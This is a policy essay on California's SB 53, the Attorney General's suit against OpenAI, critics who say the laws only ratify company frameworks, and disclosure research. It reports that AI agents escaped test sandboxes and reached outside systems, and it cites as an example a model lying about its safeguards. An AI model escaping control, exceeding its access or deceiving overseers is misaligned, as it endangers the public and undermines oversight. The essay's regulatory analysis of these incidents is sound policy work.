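In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation. Kimura's objection is fairly weak as long as most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger if legislators lowered that limit. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI in February, welcomed the company's request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers.

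OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that the changes might come too late to pass. In September, after the hearing, Mission Local still described the original, narrow reporting duty. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed, although it announced more monitoring of its own after the incident.

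### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

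OpenAI had told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The undisclosed incidents may not all have been serious, but without a duty to report them, OpenAI could decide which ones to reveal.

The lawsuit relies on two laws much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public-nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page cites only these two laws, its opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press reports a claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under that law.

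The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public with assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments. Its opening paragraphs don't name either of OpenAI's frameworks, but the description fits the legal framework, in which the company wrote that it runs models in sandboxes and continuously monitors its environments. A court could find those assurances misleading without first deciding whether each was a binding promise under SB 53.

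The older laws also offer broader remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The fines are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately.

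OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents, which gives some support to OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. The complaint is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said and did.

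Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups filed a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its models. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law let the groups ask a court to intervene.

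Both cases could let a judge rule on safety practices that SB 53 leaves to the companies. In Bonta's case, the deception claim depends partly on OpenAI's assurances, so a company that had promised less would be harder to sue on that ground. The nuisance claim could succeed against a company that had followed its framework, if the court decided that the company's tests put the public at unreasonable risk. New York's legislature tried to write a similar standard into the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor had it removed.

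## The argument that the laws only ratify what firms chose

Some critics think these laws would achieve little even if perfectly enforced, because companies would only be keeping promises they had chosen to make. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed using SB 53 as a model for federal law partly because it "does not require any level of sufficiency" in what companies promise. Gallagher extends the criticism to the New York and EU rules, which give voluntary frameworks legal weight while "leaving the substance and the verification to the AI companies themselves".

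Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws take their categories from documents that companies had already written.
2. The laws let companies set their own capability thresholds and safeguards.
3. Companies can revise both whenever they like.
4. So public authorities have endorsed private choices instead of making their own.

Both critics accept that the laws have some effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step that holds developers to their own commitments, and Gallagher thinks legislators had to build on existing practice to get anything passed.

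### Categories from company documents

Supporters of SB 53 largely agree with the critics about where its categories came from. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* described the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* found that much of the law codifies what major companies "already claim to follow". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills and found that the most demanding ones had stalled, while those that "mirror industrial practice" had become law.

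One reply is that METR, an independent evaluator, came up with the idea of these frameworks before any company published one. Companies therefore didn't shape the frameworks alone, but METR's role doesn't mean the public helped shape them, since Anthropic was free to take or ignore METR's advice.

A better reply, from CSIS, is that the company and government texts evolved together. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that SB 53 drew on. Because so many of the same people worked on these texts, it is often impossible to say whether an idea began with a company or a government. But CSIS also points out that the same few companies gave their views on almost every text, so they had more chances than anyone else to influence the result.

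Some categories clearly came from governments. Most of the state bills took their compute threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. California also requires companies to report certain kinds of deception by their models, which Wiener's office called a world first. In the office's example, a developer that catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapon requests are working would have to report it if the lie materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. These rules determine who must write a framework and what must be reported to the state, but they have little effect on the framework's contents.

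The EU's Code is the main exception to this premise. It requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation, which OpenAI had just dropped and Meta had never included, and to use outside evaluators for most new models. According to CSIS, the industry objected that the second requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The drafters kept the requirement, with exceptions, and the industry's opposition makes it hard to describe as something companies had already chosen.

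### Thresholds and safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that under SB 53 a company could write, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This probably overstates the problem. AGORA's copy of the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company with no such protocols arguably has no framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty because it failed to publish one. But a company would probably meet the definition if it ran one quick test before each release and wrote this down, along with a few lines on each of the other topics.

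The group is more convincing when it points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use, unless the company's own framework does. The legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the law's findings, which impose no duties. Brookings therefore goes too far in writing that the law's standard of catastrophic risk creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". A court can evaluate whether a company kept its promises and described its risks honestly, but SB 53 gives it no measure of how careful the company had to be.

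Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends this approach, arguing that technologists should lead because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think companies are the only alternative. In American accounting, a private non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. CSIS notes that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted a model based on independent verification organisations. Even if Ball is right about technical standards, it doesn't follow that each company should decide how much danger is acceptable.

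The EU also lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it gives officials more grounds to object. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Code calls for frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk, while SB 53 calls for frameworks that describe the company's approach. A clear, honest but weak framework could therefore comply with California's law and still fall short of the Code.

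### Revisions in the open

Defenders of the laws can reply that companies must at least explain their revisions, to the public in California and to the AI Office under the EU's Code.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

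Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not disclose 64% of these changes, though in about half of those cases they mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed. Even if such mentions count as disclosure, the accounts gave no indication of 30% of the changes.

Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. A later version dropped the figure, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version, this became an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the revision in its list of twelve changes.

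Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Readers were also less likely to learn about these changes than about those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write accounts of the changes may simply be more interested in what they have added.

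Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an account fully announced a change or only hinted at it. But when Zhu had two other models recode a sample, the overall rates changed by only a few percentage points.

Zhu also found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. Readers couldn't identify 60% of the changes made before January 2026 and 67% of those made afterwards. This is a weak test of the law, because the later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, which Anthropic doesn't use to comply with SB 53, and the framework of Naver, a South Korean company the law may not cover. For Google and Meta alone, the later figure is 62%. Two revisions can't prove much, but they give no sign that having to justify changes has made the changes easier to follow.

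xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes by Zhu's count. If xAI uses this framework to comply with SB 53, and if those changes add up to what the law calls a "material modification", it owed the public a justification. The law doesn't define that term.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A copy with all the edits marked would serve much the same purpose. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, in which it dropped its promise to pause.

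The duty to revise openly only partly answers the critics. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework and complain about the differences, but that takes a lot of work, and the state laws still let a company adopt a weaker rule if it discloses the change.

### Enforcing a promise as a public choice

Even if all three premises were true, public authorities might still have made choices of their own. Before 2026, a company could abandon its framework without legal consequences. California chose to change that, though it could have done nothing, as Congress had. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only a few of the many state bills on AI policy addressed potentially catastrophic risks, and SB 53 was the first of those few to become law.

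In April 2026 Anthropic chose to limit access to its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. California could fine a company for releasing such a model only if the company had promised in its published safety framework to hold it back.

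The state has therefore made companies' promises enforceable without specifying what they must promise. This also limits the level playing field that Wiener's office described. A careful company no longer has to compete with a large rival that publishes nothing, but the rival can still publish a much looser framework.

Wildeford argues that safety rules often start as voluntary practices. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before they became the basis of federal regulation, and legislators can add requirements when they turn voluntary practice into law. On this view, ratifying what firms already do may be only one stage of regulation, though that depends on what governments do next.

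### Which premises hold where

| Premise | EU (Code signatories) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories come from company documents | Partly; the Code adds risks and outside tests that some companies had left out | Mostly | Mostly, by way of California | Mostly, but the audit goes beyond most companies' promises |
| Companies set thresholds and safeguards | Thresholds, yes; safeguards must meet some minimum conditions | Yes | Yes, but they must explain them in detail | Yes |
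| Companies can revise freely | They need no permission, but can't fall below the state of the art | Yes, with a published reason | Yes, with a published reason | Yes, with a published reason |

The argument is therefore strongest against California. New York and Illinois have added more disclosure and checking, which make a weak framework easier to notice but don't forbid it. The conclusion is too sweeping for the EU, though the critics are right about the thresholds. Gallagher overlooks these differences in claiming that the EU imposes "similar obligations" to those in the American states.

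### The "trust but verify" defence

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They accept that companies design their own safeguards, and argue that this is how governments can learn enough to regulate well. In their view, a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later policies can draw on, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Singer and colleagues don't think the law should be the final word on governing AI.

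Suppose four companies report that outside experts spent 100 hours attacking their safeguards before each release, and a fifth reports 10. A legislature that wanted to require 100 hours would already know it was feasible. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue in their discussion of frameworks that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, this is evidence against claims that such commitments are impractical.

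California's law does much more to secure trust than to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes the governor's working group, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach to California and warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group's example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

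Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and says the three finished their work on it beforehand. The moves don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people less involved with the law or the companies.

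### What would show that disclosure works

If the defence is right, officials should be learning about dangers they would otherwise have missed. One test comes in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing yearly reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems, so a first report with few incidents or none would suggest that the law's definition of an incident excludes most of the evidence the law was supposed to produce. Outsiders will find this hard to investigate because the report will be anonymised and California's public records law doesn't apply to the companies' original submissions.

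Early experience in the EU is not encouraging. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a code-sharing service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

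The disclosures also need enough detail for officials to compare companies. Wiener's office acknowledged that SB 53's disclosures would be "more high level" than those the EU receives, but argued that publishing them would make companies more accountable. Publication lets academics and rival companies find mistakes that an understaffed regulator might miss. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the bill's late amendments, and simpler disclosures will usually contain less evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a related problem in another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. It says the law combines "high aspirations" with "low enforcement", and warns that enforcing disclosure can take resources away from policing more harmful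 conduct.

Independent checks would make the disclosures more credible. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois' audits should eventually show how often companies' public accounts match their records.

The most direct sign of success would be a new minimum standard based on companies' disclosures. OpenAI's August 2026 request for stricter California rules comes closest so far, but it followed the Hugging Face incident, which came to light without SB 53.

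Congress could also stop the process before the evidence leads to any changes in the rules. If it overrode the state laws, as OpenAI's federal blueprint proposes, and gave no agency the power to update the rules, what was supposed to be a first step could remain unchanged. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to give an agency that power, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should.

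Time is also a problem. Wildeford thinks voluntary practice is a sensible place to start, but notes that aviation had decades to turn experience into rules. AI is changing much faster, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it.

### The complaint that the laws already go too far

Other critics think the states have imposed too much. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country by pushing costly rules that will derail AI innovation. In *The Regulatory State(s)*, a 2026 Hoover Institution podcast episode, the economist Patrick McLaughlin discussed a "50-state tollbooth problem", comparing AI developers to merchants in medieval Germany who had to keep stopping as they shipped goods along the Rhine. FREOPP, a free-market think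 tank, counted 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states by March 2026. It expects most of them to make AI harder to build in America without making anyone safer, while China develops more advanced technology.

Much of this complaint concerns state AI law in general. FREOPP's examples from California include rules on companion chatbots and training data as well as the duty to publish a framework. That duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already had frameworks. The tollbooth comparison also fits the frontier laws less well than other state AI laws, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. CSIS found that state bills on frontier AI tend to lose their most controversial provisions and become more alike as they progress. Because of the remaining differences, a company may still have to meet two deadlines for reporting the same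 incident, pay a share of the costs of New York's new office and hire an auditor for Illinois.

CSIS raises a narrower objection to the Illinois law, which places duties on outside evaluators as well as developers. Many evaluators are independent researchers, and the risk of penalties could discourage them from working in a field that already has too few people.

FREOPP's complaint overlaps with the ratification argument. If a law mostly makes companies write down what they would have done anyway, it won't prevent many disasters, and even a modest cost is harder to justify. FREOPP concludes that most state AI bills are not worth having, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to set minimum safety standards. Both conclusions depend on how useful the disclosures turn out to be.
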